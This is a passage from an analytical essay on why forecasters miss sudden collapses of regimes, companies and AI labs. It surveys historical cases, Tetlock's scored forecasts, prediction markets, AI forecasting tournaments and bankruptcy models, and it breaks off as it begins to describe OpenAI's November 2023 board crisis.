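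In 1976 the French demographer Emmanuel Todd predicted in *La chute finale* (The Final Fall) that the Soviet Union would collapse in ten, twenty or thirty years. It collapsed fifteen years later. His best-known evidence was a rise in infant deaths from 22.9 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 27.9 in 1974, after which the government stopped publishing the figures. The demographers Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver later argued that much of the rise came from better counting, so Todd's forecast may have rested partly on an error in the data.

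The sociologist Randall Collins, who defended structural prediction, based his forecast on geography. In a paper drafted around 1980 and published in 1986, he argued that the Soviet Union had too many hostile neighbours and too many distant, ethnically different territories to hold down, and that the strain would weaken it over several decades. He was right about the overextension, but the collapse came much sooner than his theory suggested.

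In September 1977, the British newspaper columnist Bernard Levin forecast that change in the Soviet Union would come from officials who had kept their real opinions to themselves, which is close to Kuran's later theory. He suggested it would happen on 14 July 1989. Of the forecasts made before the collapse, his had the best mechanism and nearly the best date. But he chose the date for neatness, because it was the 200th anniversary of the storming of the Bastille, and he left no method that others could reuse.

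### The Arab uprisings of 2011

A Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire on 17 December 2010 after an official confiscated his goods. Tunisia's president, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, fled four weeks later. On 25 January 2011, the first day of Egypt's mass protests, the US secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, said that the government of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, was stable. The head of Israeli military intelligence, Aviv Kochavi, told a parliamentary committee the same thing that day. Mubarak resigned 17 days later, on 11 February. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a senior CIA official, told the Senate that month that the agency had warned of instability in Egypt late in 2010 but had not known what would trigger it.

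University specialists were just as surprised. Gregory Gause, a political scientist, examined why in *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2011). He admitted that he had been "spectacularly wrong" to describe Washington's authoritarian Arab allies as stable bets in an earlier article for the magazine.

Gause traces the error to the question specialists were asking. Most Arab regimes had survived since about 1970, so researchers tried to explain why and emphasized strong security forces and state control of the economy. Officers had often overthrown Arab governments in the 1950s and 1960s, but once those coups stopped, few people studied the armies as actors with their own interests, and specialists assumed that soldiers would defend the ruler.

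The armies responded very differently to the Arab Spring uprisings. Tunisia and Egypt had relatively professional armies that were not the ruler's personal instruments, and they let the president fall. In Libya and Yemen the forces split, and units under the ruler's relatives fought on. In Syria and Bahrain, where the ruler and many commanders belonged to the same religious minority, the army stayed loyal. Gause saw this pattern only afterwards, so it has not passed an out-of-sample test. Still, it suggests that it is useful to ask whether the officers could keep their positions without the ruler.

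He also thought specialists had underrated the sense of shared Arab identity that helped the protests spread. Models that treat countries as independent handle common shocks like the uprisings badly. If each of 20 Arab states had an independent 2% chance of losing its leader irregularly in a year, roughly the world average in Beger and colleagues' data, four or more would lose their leaders this way in the same year about once in 1,700 years. Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen all lost theirs within about 13 months.

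### Afghanistan, 2021

In April 2021, President Joe Biden announced that American troops would leave Afghanistan by 11 September. The Taliban, which had governed the country until 2001, entered Kabul on 15 August, before the withdrawal was complete. Officials' estimates of how long the Afghan government would last had shrunk over the year, according to reports in *The New York Times* in March, in *The Wall Street Journal* in June and by Reuters in August.

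| Date of report | Estimate | Days until Kabul fell |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | The Taliban could control much of the country within two to three years of a US exit without a peace deal | 142 |
| 23 June | The government could fall six months after the withdrawal | 53 |
| 11 August | The Taliban could isolate Kabul in 30 days and take it in 90 | 4 |

Each revision was in the right direction but too small. A forecaster who can predict that the next estimate will be lower should already have lowered the current one. Three reports are too few to prove a pattern, but a reader in August who had seen the estimate fall from two years to six months to 90 days had reason to expect it to fall further.

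Some officials did expect a faster collapse. On 13 July, 23 embassy staff sent a dissent cable warning that Kabul could fall soon after the troops left. Douglas London, a former CIA counterterrorism chief for the region, wrote after the fall that the agency had given different timelines for different scenarios, and that in some of them the Afghan forces gave up within days. If his account is right, the failure was partly one of communication, because "six months" was one of several estimates, each depending on what the United States and the Afghan government did. But General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, said he had seen nothing that indicated a collapse in 11 days.

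The Afghan army dissolved quickly because Taliban commanders offered local deals to soldiers and officials. Each surrender gave others more reason to surrender, in the kind of cascade Kuran describes. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August, and Kabul fell nine days later. The American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction concluded in 2022 that the most important immediate cause of the collapse was the US decision to withdraw troops and contractors, which destroyed the army's morale. On paper the government had about 300,000 troops and police, so an analyst who counted soldiers and weapons would have expected a long siege.

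### What forecasters saw

The table covers the main official and specialist forecasts in each case, leaving out individual outsiders such as Todd and Lubrani.

| Case | Weakness | Date | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1979 | Seen, but analysts thought the Shah could cope | Missed until about ten weeks before | Missed: they expected a crackdown or a split opposition |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Seen: economic decline from the 1970s, political crisis from 1989 | Mostly missed: expected within five years, six months before | Partly seen: the CIA described a failed coup four months ahead |
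| Arab uprisings, 2011 | Partly seen | Missed | Missed: specialists expected the armies to protect the rulers |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | Seen | Missed: 90 days, four days before | Mostly missed: officials expected a longer military defeat |

In Iran, Egypt and Afghanistan, forecasters were most wrong about whether soldiers would fight for the government. Economic and demographic data reveal little about this, and the soldiers themselves may not know until they have to choose.

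### Predictions of collapse that failed

These cases are well known because they surprised people, so they cannot show how often forecasters are too slow to see a collapse. Forecasters also predict collapses that come much later or not at all. In March 1988, American agencies judged that Mohammad Najibullah's communist government in Afghanistan would not long survive the Soviet withdrawal. It lasted more than three years after the last Soviet troops left, and was still in power when the Soviet Union dissolved. In February 2022, six months after the surprise in Kabul, Milley reportedly told members of Congress that a Russian invasion could take Kyiv within 72 hours. The Ukrainian army held the city. Analysts had underestimated its will to fight, after overestimating the Afghan army's the year before.

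In 1997 the CIA convened a panel of experts on North Korea, which had lost its Soviet support and was suffering a famine. Most doubted that things could continue as they were for more than five years, but the Kim family was still in power decades later.

Jack Goldstone, later the lead author of the instability model, predicted in *The Coming Chinese Collapse* (1995) that China would face a terminal crisis within 10 to 15 years, citing population pressure, discontented workers and peasants, and a weakening state. Gordon Chang, a lawyer and commentator, predicted in *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001) that the People's Republic would fall within five years, or perhaps ten. When 2011 ended with the party still in power, he moved the date to 2012 and advised readers to "bet on it". David Shambaugh, a leading scholar of the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in 2015 that the endgame of its rule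 had begun, but he gave no date by which to judge the forecast.

Igor Panarin, a Russian professor and former KGB analyst, predicted for more than a decade that the United States would break into six parts in 2010.

At the great-power rate of 0.5% a year, the chance of a regime breakdown over 15 years is about 7%, which gives a rough check on the Chinese forecasts. Goldstone had specific reasons to go higher in 1995, six years after the Tiananmen protests, but "we can expect" a crisis implies a probability above 50%. He would have needed very strong evidence to go that far above the base rate. The party's survival doesn't prove he was wrong about its weaknesses, because a country can come close to a revolution without anyone seeing it.

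The outsiders who predicted the Soviet collapse look less impressive beside those whose predictions failed. Someone who announced every year from 1950 to 1990 that the Soviet Union would collapse within ten years would have been right in the last ten of 41 announcements, even if they knew no more in 1985 than in 1955. Amalrik, Todd, Collins and Levin reasoned much better than that, but readers remember them because the Soviet Union fell, and few people now read the writers who expected it to fall in the 1950s. To test whether forecasters have skill, researchers need to collect forecasts before the outcomes are known, with a probability and a deadline for each, and count all of them.

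## Scored forecasters and prediction markets

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on events he could check later. By 2003 he had more than 80,000 estimates from 284 people, which he analyzed in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a party keeping, strengthening or losing its hold on power.

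Tetlock and colleagues confirm that the experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields on questions in the experts' own field, but reject reviewers' comparison of the experts with dart-throwing chimpanzees. On leader turnover, the experts had trouble beating a rule that projected the base rate, so knowing a country well helped little more than knowing how often leaders lose office.

### The "almost right" defence

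In 1988 Tetlock asked specialists whether the Soviet Communist Party would still be firmly in power in 1993. Almost as many said yes as no, and the party lost power in 1991. Across seven sets of similar questions, experts who said they were at least 80% sure were right about 45% of the time.

Tetlock then asked the experts to explain the results. Many who had expected the party to survive said they were almost right, because the plotters of August 1991 nearly succeeded. They argued that the party would still have been in charge if the plotters had been more resolute and less drunk, or if officers had obeyed orders to fire on civilians. Other experts said they were wrong only about the timing, or that a shock from outside their field had upset a sound forecast. Those who had forecast correctly rarely volunteered that they had almost been wrong.

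The defence has some merit, because the coup could have gone the other way and one outcome can't refute a probability. But close calls should also count against some forecasts that came true, and the experts used them only to excuse forecasts that failed. Tetlock also found that experts who had been wrong changed their confidence much less than their own earlier answers required. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert was 80% sure of a theory that gave the party a 90% chance of surviving, and put the other 20% on a rival theory that gave it a 40% chance. After the party fell, the expert's confidence in the first theory should have dropped to 40%, because the rival theory had made the collapse six times as likely.

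### Borders, from 1997 to 2022

Most of Tetlock's questions covered five years or less, but a few looked 25 years ahead, and he and his colleagues could not score them until 2022. One set, from 1997, asked whether national borders would change. It is the closest thing to a long-range test of forecasts of state breakdown, since some of its questions asked whether a country would split.

There were 34 forecasters and 40 questions. Some questions covered pairs of countries in a dispute, such as Russia and Ukraine or China and Taiwan. Others covered countries where a region might secede, such as Canada and Sudan. Forecasters gave probabilities of change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Nine of them counted as experts because they had written about secession, civil war or border disputes. Nine of the 40 changes happened within 25 years, including the secession of South Sudan and Russia's seizure of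 Ukrainian territory.

Each answer in the table counts as a separate forecast, so one forecaster's three answers on Sudan count as three. The last row is calculated from the published counts.

| | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | .097 | .092 |
| Forecasts above 50% | 74 | 151 |
| Of these, how many came true | 56 (76%) | 110 (73%) |
| Forecasts below 50% where the border did change | 96 | 214 |
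| Share of changes that forecasters had put above 50% | 37% | 34% |

The experts did no better than the non-experts, whose small lead is well within what chance would produce. Both groups beat the base rate, which would have scored about .128 if applied to every question. When either group thought a change more likely than not, it was right about three times in four, but both groups missed about two-thirds of the changes. The Goldstone model, by contrast, caught most onsets of instability but raised many false alarms.

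Forecasts also got less accurate the further ahead the events were. The Brier score rose by about .005 for each extra year, 2.5 times as fast as on a parallel set of questions about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. On the nuclear questions, however, the experts beat the others, with an average score of .034 against .057. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helps where specialists can learn from feedback which of their beliefs have predictive value.

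The study's design limits what it can show about collapse. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they asked for rapid answers, at about one country a minute. The probability scale ran from 0 to 1 in crude steps of 0.1, and the instructions told forecasters to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers, on borders and nuclear weapons together, were zero. A forecaster who accepted the great-power breakdown rate of 0.5% a year would have had to write zero for five years (2.5%) and for ten (4.9%), and 0.1 for 25 years (11.8%). At the two shorter horizons, the scale could not distinguish that forecaster from someone who thought collapse impossible.

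Forecasters who saw some risk tended to raise their estimates too slowly as the period lengthened. If the risk is constant, someone who gives 20% for five years should give 36% for ten and 67% for 25, but most people's answers for the longer periods were lower.

The study also shows how a forecaster can look good by giving low odds to rare disasters. The proliferation experts in the 1997 group put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% and the others put it at 13%, so the experts scored better when no war came. If a war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of .85 against the others' .73 on the ten- and 25-year questions. Likewise, forecasters who have scored well so far by giving low odds to the fall of the Chinese or American government would score worse than those who gave higher odds if that government fell.

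### Tournaments and the question of Assad

Tetlock's next project was much larger and forecast over much shorter horizons. His Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers and won a forecasting tournament of nearly 500 questions that the US intelligence community's research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. He called the top 2% of forecasters each year "superforecasters". They kept their lead from one year to the next, which luck would not explain.

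Several questions asked whether a ruler, such as Syria's president Bashar al-Assad, would still be in office on a given date. The project's headline scores pool these with questions about elections, treaties and markets, so they do not show how well anyone forecast the fall of governments. Nearly every question closed between a month and a year after it opened. Most rulers survive a period that short, so forecasters who leaned towards no change could score well without being able to spot the exceptions.

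In one of the project's experiments, described in Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), researchers asked some people for the chance that Assad's regime would fall within three months, and others for the chance within six. Ordinary forecasters said 40% and 41%, as if the extra three months made almost no difference. Superforecasters said 15% and 24%. Their answers were nearly consistent, since a constant risk of 15% every three months comes to 28% over six.

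The estimate of 15% a quarter was probably still too high. At that rate, a regime has about even odds of lasting a little over a year, and Assad was still in power nine years after the book came out. Forecasters had thought the regime fragile in the early 2010s, but by 2023 the Arab League had readmitted Syria, and most governments treated Assad as the winner of the civil war. Few people expected the regime to fall when rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began an offensive in the north on 27 November 2024. They took Aleppo within days and Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Moscow.

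Assad's fall was both a leader exit and a regime change. As in Kabul, the army mostly stopped fighting, and Assad's foreign protectors, Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, were too weak or too busy to save him. Outsiders could see that his protectors were stretched, but they could not easily tell how Syrian soldiers would respond. The task force's model would not have helped because it excludes countries already in a civil war.

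### Venezuela and Iran: leaders go, regimes may stay

By 2026, traders on prediction markets were continuously pricing events like these. On Polymarket, the largest such market for politics, they buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 20 cents therefore implies a probability of about 20%.

US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on 3 January 2026. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) reports that one account bet $38,500 on his capture and made a profit of about $485,000. If the account held its contracts to the end, it paid an average of about 7 cents each, so other traders put the chance at about 7% shortly before the raid. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and the same party kept governing, so this was a leader exit by foreign force, without a regime change at the time.

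The next test was Iran, where protests spread across the country after its currency collapsed. US President Donald Trump threatened to hit Iran "very hard" if the violence against protesters continued. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Ali Khamenei, Supreme Leader since 1989. The table gives the market prices before and after his death.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Price |
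|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Khamenei out by 30 June | 34% |
| Mid-January | Khamenei out by 31 January | 18% |
| Mid-January | Khamenei out by 31 March | 29% |
| Mid-January | Khamenei out by 30 June | 45% |
| Early February | Khamenei out during 2026 (on Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange) | Above 50% |
| Early March | Regime falls by 31 March | 13% |
| Early March | Regime falls by 31 December | 51% |
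| June | Regime falls by 31 December | About 10% |
| Summer | Regime falls by 30 September | 2% |

The first row comes from IntelliNews' *Polymarket market shows 34% chance of Khamenei leaving Iran leadership by June* (2026), which reported that the price stayed below 25% for most of December and rose in January, after the raid on Caracas and during the protests. Traders may have thought that one attack on a foreign leader made another more likely. If so, Maduro's capture would be a common shock to the Venezuelan and Iranian governments.

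The prices in the next three rows, from Crowdfund Insider's *Active Betting on Iran Regime Change on Polymarket* (2026), show when traders thought Khamenei was most at risk. Traders gave an 18% chance that he would go in the last two weeks or so of January. If he survived those weeks, the chance that he would go in February or March was (29 − 18) / (100 − 18), or 13%, which is about 7% a month. So traders thought the protests were the most dangerous time for him, and he got through them.

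The forecasts still did better than a base rate. About 2% of leaders a year leave office irregularly, and a man in his mid-eighties has very roughly a 10% chance of dying within a year, which together give about a 2.5% chance of the event by the end of March. Because the event happened, the market's 29% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.50 and the base rate gets 0.95, where lower is better. Traders had seen a real danger weeks ahead, but much of it was probably the public threat of an American attack. They might have seen much less if the danger had come only from Iran's own soldiers or citizens.

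### What a contract pays for

The Kalshi and Polymarket prices in the table measured different things, although the contracts had almost the same title. Sethi explains in *Trading on Violence* that Polymarket's contract paid out in full when Khamenei died, while Kalshi's settled at the last price before his death. Kalshi's chief executive defended its rule, arguing that a regulated exchange should not let people profit directly from assassination.

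The rule changes what the price means. Let *a* be the chance that he leaves office alive before the deadline and *d* the chance that he dies in office before it. If the price *p* stays the same until he dies, a fair price satisfies

p = a + d × p, so p = a / (1 − d)

If Khamenei had a 10% chance of leaving office alive and a 30% chance of dying in office, the Polymarket contract should cost 40 cents and the Kalshi contract about 14. A Kalshi price above 50 cents meant that he would probably leave office alive if he did not die first. Few traders can have believed that. Many were furious when the exchange did not pay them in full, which suggests that they had relied on the contract's title. Readers need both the price and the settlement rule to infer a probability.

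In early March, after Khamenei's death, prediction markets put the chance that the Islamic Republic would fall at 13% by the end of the month and 51% by the end of the year, according to *Iran on Markets, Markets on Iran*, a post on an economics blog. The blogger thought most of the year's odds on world leaders were too high and was tempted to bet that "nothing ever happens". Past air campaigns give some support for that view. Slobodan Milošević stayed in power for more than a year after NATO bombed Serbia in 1999. Libya's government fell during NATO's bombing in 2011, but rebels did the fighting on the ground.

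By June the price had dropped to about 10%. Part of that drop was inevitable as months passed without a collapse. The March prices imply a risk of about 6% a month from April on, which would give a regime still standing at the start of June about a 36% chance of falling by the end of the year. The rest of the drop, from 36% to 10%, reflects traders changing their minds, presumably because the state kept functioning. Over the summer, Orrery's *Will the Iranian regime fall by September 30?* listed a fall by that date at 2 cents, with payment based on a consensus of credible reporting.

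Khamenei's death immediately settled the Polymarket contract on his exit, while the price of another contract still implied a 51% chance that the regime would fall by the end of the year. This shows that traders could distinguish a leader's exit from a regime change. If the regime lasts the year, the 51% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.26, almost the same as a coin toss. That would not show the forecast was a mistake, because an event at even odds fails to happen half the time.

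Armed rebels overthrew the regime in Syria, while foreign forces removed the leaders of Venezuela and Iran. None of the three was an unarmed uprising of the kind Kuran's theory describes, and Iran's protests in January did not bring down the government. A forecaster who counts all three as evidence that regimes are fragile will overestimate the risk to China or the United States, since a foreign raid on a large nuclear power's leader is much less likely.

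### Trading on secrets

Some of the best-timed bets on these events probably relied on inside information rather than forecasting. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged a special forces soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, with using classified information to bet on Maduro's removal. Bloomberg Law's *Soldier Charged With Using Classified Data to Bet on Maduro* (2026) reports their allegations that he helped plan the raid, opened a Polymarket account about a week before it, and made more than $400,000.

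Six newly created accounts made about $1.2 million in total from bets placed before the attack on Iran. Mitts and Ofir describe one that placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike. In *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, Overton and Pan (2026) found that between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC, traders put large sums into bets on an imminent attack, and the strikes began at 06:15.

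There are signs of a wider pattern. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers every market Polymarket settled from 2021 to early March 2026. The analysts looked at "longshot" bets, in which an account spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, no more than 35% of such bets should win.

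| Markets | Longshot bets that won |
|---|---|
| All | 14% |
| Political | 25% |
| Military and defence | 52% |

A 52% success rate for longshot bets is too high if prices were accurate, but traders may have underrated the chance of war. The analysts point out that many longshot bets on Donald Trump won in 2024, when the public had misjudged the election and no insider could have known the result. A stronger hint of insider trading is that in military markets, more longshot bets backed the winning side than the losing side in the last 12 hours.

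Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets for unusual bets and flagged about 211,000 combinations of an account and a market. These bets won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in anomalous profit. The high success rate is partly expected, because profitability is one of the screen's five signals. Mitts and Ofir also concede that they cannot rule out coincidence in any given case.

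Insider trading makes a prediction market's price more accurate, but a price that jumps an hour before a strike doesn't help someone writing a scenario about 2030. It also distorts the track record, because researchers who score markets on their final prices will credit forecasters with foresight when a few traders already knew the outcome.

Insiders also have advance knowledge of some kinds of collapse more often than others. An air strike, a coup or a company board's vote has planners, and someone close to them can trade on what they know. An uprising usually has no planners, and even its leader may not know the date, as Khomeini did not in 1978. A sudden jump in a market price may therefore be good evidence of a coming strike, coup or board vote, but the lack of a jump is little evidence about whether an uprising will start next week.

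### Why long-range prices are worse

Almost all the money in prediction markets is in contracts that settle within a year, and the prices of longer ones have a built-in bias. Suppose a contract on the fall of a stable government within three years costs 6 cents, and a trader is sure that the true chance is 1%. The trader can buy the other side for 94 cents and wait three years for a dollar, a return of about 2% a year before allowing for the chance of losing everything. A savings account may pay more, so traders have little reason to correct the price. Exchanges that pay interest on open positions reduce the problem.

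Prices for unlikely events several years away are therefore likely to be too high, and the bias is largest for the events that AI scenarios leave out. In early February, according to the same economics blog, markets gave a 44% chance that Trump would leave office before his term ends in January 2029 and a 16% chance that he would leave during 2026. A scenario writer should lower the 44% to allow for the cost of waiting for a payout, but even 22% would be too high to ignore in a scenario where American policy depends on one person.

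### AI forecasters

AI systems can now forecast almost any question on request, so people no longer have to wait for a market or a panel of experts. The forecasting website Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup each season, with about fifty questions. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives "Will the US attack Iran?" as an example. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third. An AI won for the first time that summer, when AI systems took the first two places, as AFP reported in October.

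A second comparison on the same site pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems, or "bots". The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened, averaged over all questions. Zero is a tie, and a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the people did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the whole series:

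| Round | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The individual rankings are less even, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Adding more bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

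This is strong evidence that AI can use public information to forecast the next few months as well as very good human forecasters can. The bots could not see the professionals' answers, so they were not copying them. Copying is a concern on another test, ForecastBench, where forecasters were shown the market price. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench results, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters did worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it.

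Parity on these questions is very weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare breakdowns. The spring comparison used 99 shared questions that closed between January and May, typically on subjects such as company sales and stock-market filings. Hardly any can have been about the fall of a government, and in any that were, the government most likely survived. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sound advice for a tournament, but it will make a bot late to predict almost every regime collapse that does happen.

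A score can hide the problem because it can depend almost entirely on whether a single rare event happens during the test. Suppose a tournament asks 100 separate questions about whether some government will collapse, and the true chance is 1% each time. The professionals say 1%, and a bot says 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that no government collapses, and the bot then beats the professionals by 0.9 points a question, more than three times the gap in the summer results, although its forecasts were ten times too low. If one government does collapse, the bot loses 230 points to the professionals on that question and finishes 1.4 points a question behind.

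AI forecasters have also been weaker on conditional forecasts, which AI scenarios need most. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that models from about a year earlier did significantly worse on questions like "if this happens, how likely is that?" when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them. Researchers in the field told Alexander that models are gradually improving at this but are still worse than the best people.

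Forecasters have a poor record on AI, too. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. Forecasting political collapse in an AI race means predicting both political collapse, where surprises are rare, and AI progress, where forecasters keep underestimating the speed of change. Nobody has yet scored forecasts that combine the two.

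The main advantage of AI forecasters here is their low cost. A research group could ask one every month for the chance that each of the world's governments will fall within a year, and publish and keep every answer. Statistical models already do something similar, but an AI can also read news about a mutinous garrison or a president's illness. Evidence of the forecasts' accuracy would still build up slowly. Beger and colleagues counted about 45 irregular leadership changes in 13 years, or three to four a year. At that rate, collecting 35 would take about a decade, and few of them would be in countries that resemble China or the United States.

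## How labs and other companies fail

Companies fail much more often than governments, so researchers have far more cases to learn from. US listed companies went bankrupt 377 times between 1998 and 2022, over about 104,000 company-years, a rate of 0.36% a year. Companies also publish audited accounts, and traders price their shares every day, so bankruptcy should be one of the easier sudden failures to forecast. But the best-known AI labs to collapse so far did not go bankrupt, and some still had plenty of money.

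### Scores built from company accounts

In 1968 Edward Altman, a finance professor at New York University, combined five ratios into one number, the Z-score:

Z = 1.2A + 1.4B + 3.3C + 0.6D + 1.0E

A is working capital (short-term assets minus short-term debts), B is accumulated profit, C is the year's operating profit and E is sales, each divided by total assets. D is the market value of the shares divided by total debts. Altman read a score below 1.81 as a sign of coming bankruptcy and a score above 2.99 as safe.

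Edward Altman fitted the Z-score's weights to 66 manufacturers, half of which had gone bankrupt. One year ahead, the score correctly flagged 31 of the 33 bankruptcies and wrongly flagged one of the 33 survivors. It flagged 72% of the bankruptcies two years ahead, 48% three years ahead and 29% four years ahead. The Goldstone model of political instability lost much less accuracy over four years, which suggests that the Z-score detects a decline already under way.

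Bankruptcies are so rare that even a score this accurate would give mostly false warnings. In 10,000 company-years with 36 bankruptcies, it would give about 34 correct warnings and 300 false ones, a precision of about 10%. *Financial Distress Prediction in an International Context* (2017), which Altman wrote with three colleagues, put the general model's accuracy at about 0.75 in most countries. Refitting the model to each country and adding variables raised its accuracy above 0.90.

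Shumway's *Forecasting Bankruptcy More Accurately* (2001) identified a flaw in earlier bankruptcy models. They use one year of data per company, usually the last one before a bankruptcy. If a company looks weak for eight years and fails in the ninth, the model is fitted to the year of failure but not to the eight years of survival, so it overstates the danger of looking weak. Shumway's hazard model uses every year of data for each company. In this model, about half the accounting ratios from earlier models were not significant predictors, while a company's market size, recent share returns and share price volatility were strongly related to bankruptcy.

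In tests on later years, about three-quarters of the companies that went bankrupt had been in the riskiest tenth of Shumway's ranking. That is slightly better than the Goldstone model's result for countries, which was 14 out of 21. But bankruptcy is rare, with 36 cases in 10,000 company-years, so fewer than 3% of the companies in that top tenth would fail within the year.

### What market prices add, and what they missed

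Another group of measures relies almost entirely on prices. The economist Robert Merton pointed out in 1974 that shareholders own whatever is left after a company pays its debts, so the level and volatility of the share price indicate how close the company is to owing more than it owns. Suppose a company has assets worth $100 million, must repay $60 million in a year, and its assets typically gain or lose 20% in a year. Its assets would have to fall by twice that much before it defaulted, which has a chance of about 2% if the changes follow a bell curve. If its assets typically gain or lose 40%, one typical fall would be enough, and the chance is about 16%.

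The price of insurance against default gives a more direct estimate. If insuring a debt costs 2% of its value a year and lenders expect to lose 60% of that value in a default, the implied hazard rate is 2% / 0.6, or about 3.3% a year. This normally overstates the chance of default, because insurers also charge for bearing the risk.

Enron, an energy trader, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. The main credit-rating agencies had rated its debt investment grade until four days earlier. The company had hidden debts in partnerships and overstated its profits, so any risk score based on its accounts was also wrong. Its share price was a better warning, having fallen more than 60% from its peak by mid-October. But many technology and energy shares fell that far in 2001, and most of those companies survived.

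Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, had a single-A credit rating when it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The Z-score was not designed for banks, which normally run on borrowed money. Lehman had also used a bookkeeping device to move about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of each quarter. On the last trading day before the filing, insuring its debt cost about 7% of the insured amount per year, which implies a 12% chance of default within the next year. Investors saw that Lehman was in trouble but did not expect it to fail within days.

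### Why the models fit AI labs badly

Bankruptcy models fit frontier labs badly because labs spend heavily on research and lose money. According to the Spokane Journal of Business, accounts do not record research as an asset, which makes the models' ratios less useful, and it is hard to tell which loss-making companies will go bankrupt. In Altman's 1968 tests, the Z-score wrongly predicted bankruptcy for 14 of 66 manufacturers that had lost money but survived.

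A lab's Z-score mostly measures how highly investors currently value it. A hypothetical lab has assets of $100 billion, debts of $40 billion, working capital of $40 billion, yearly sales of $40 billion, an operating loss of $20 billion and accumulated losses of $60 billion. If investors value its shares at $800 billion, its Z-score is 11.4, which is extremely safe. If they cut that valuation by 80% and nothing else changes, the score falls to 1.8, which is in the danger zone. Altman's version for private companies uses the accounting value of the owners' stake instead of the market value. It gives the same lab a score of 0.2, and anything below 1.23 means danger.

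Outsiders also know less about private companies. Xu (2014), in *Forecasting Bankruptcy with Incomplete Information*, used more than two million company-months of data from 1979 to 2012 to build hazard models that allow for errors in the accounts. Allowing for these errors improved forecasts, most of all where the information was worst.

This problem became smaller in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google was already part of a listed company. Forecasters can now apply Shumway's and Merton's methods to most of the leading American labs, although Anthropic has only a few weeks of share prices. These methods still forecast only bankruptcy, not a boardroom coup or the departure of the staff.

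### Runs

Silicon Valley Bank, which served many American start-ups, showed how fast a company can fail once its customers start to leave. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and asked for another $100 billion on Friday, together more than four-fifths of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank that Friday. Until Wednesday, Moody's had rated it A3, a fairly strong credit rating.

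The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained the logic of bank runs in 1983. Suppose 100 people each deposit $1 in a bank. The bank keeps $20 in cash and lends $80. The loans will bring in $96 if the bank waits, but only $48 if it has to sell them today. If 20 people need their money now, the bank pays them in cash and the other 80 later get $1.20 each. If all 100 want their money now, the bank can raise only $68, so the first 68 people get $1 each and the last 32 get nothing.

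In this example, depositors do better by waiting if fewer than 36 people withdraw, and better by withdrawing if more than 36 do. So a depositor who thinks the bank is sound should still withdraw if they expect more than 36 others to. As in Kuran's model, the outcome depends on what people expect of one another, so the same bank can survive or fail.

Diamond and Dybvig showed that deposit insurance can prevent a bank run, because insured customers have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. About 94% of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the insured limit. Many customers also knew the same investors and read the same messages, so they learned of the danger within hours of one another.

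Staff and investors can run on a lab the way depositors run on a bank. A researcher's shares are worth little if most colleagues leave, and an investor's stake is worth little if no one else joins the next funding round. Neither group has anything like deposit insurance.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and owed no duty to the company's investors. Around noon in California on Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They made the technology chief, Mira Murati, interim leader. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned that evening, and then three senior researchers did too.

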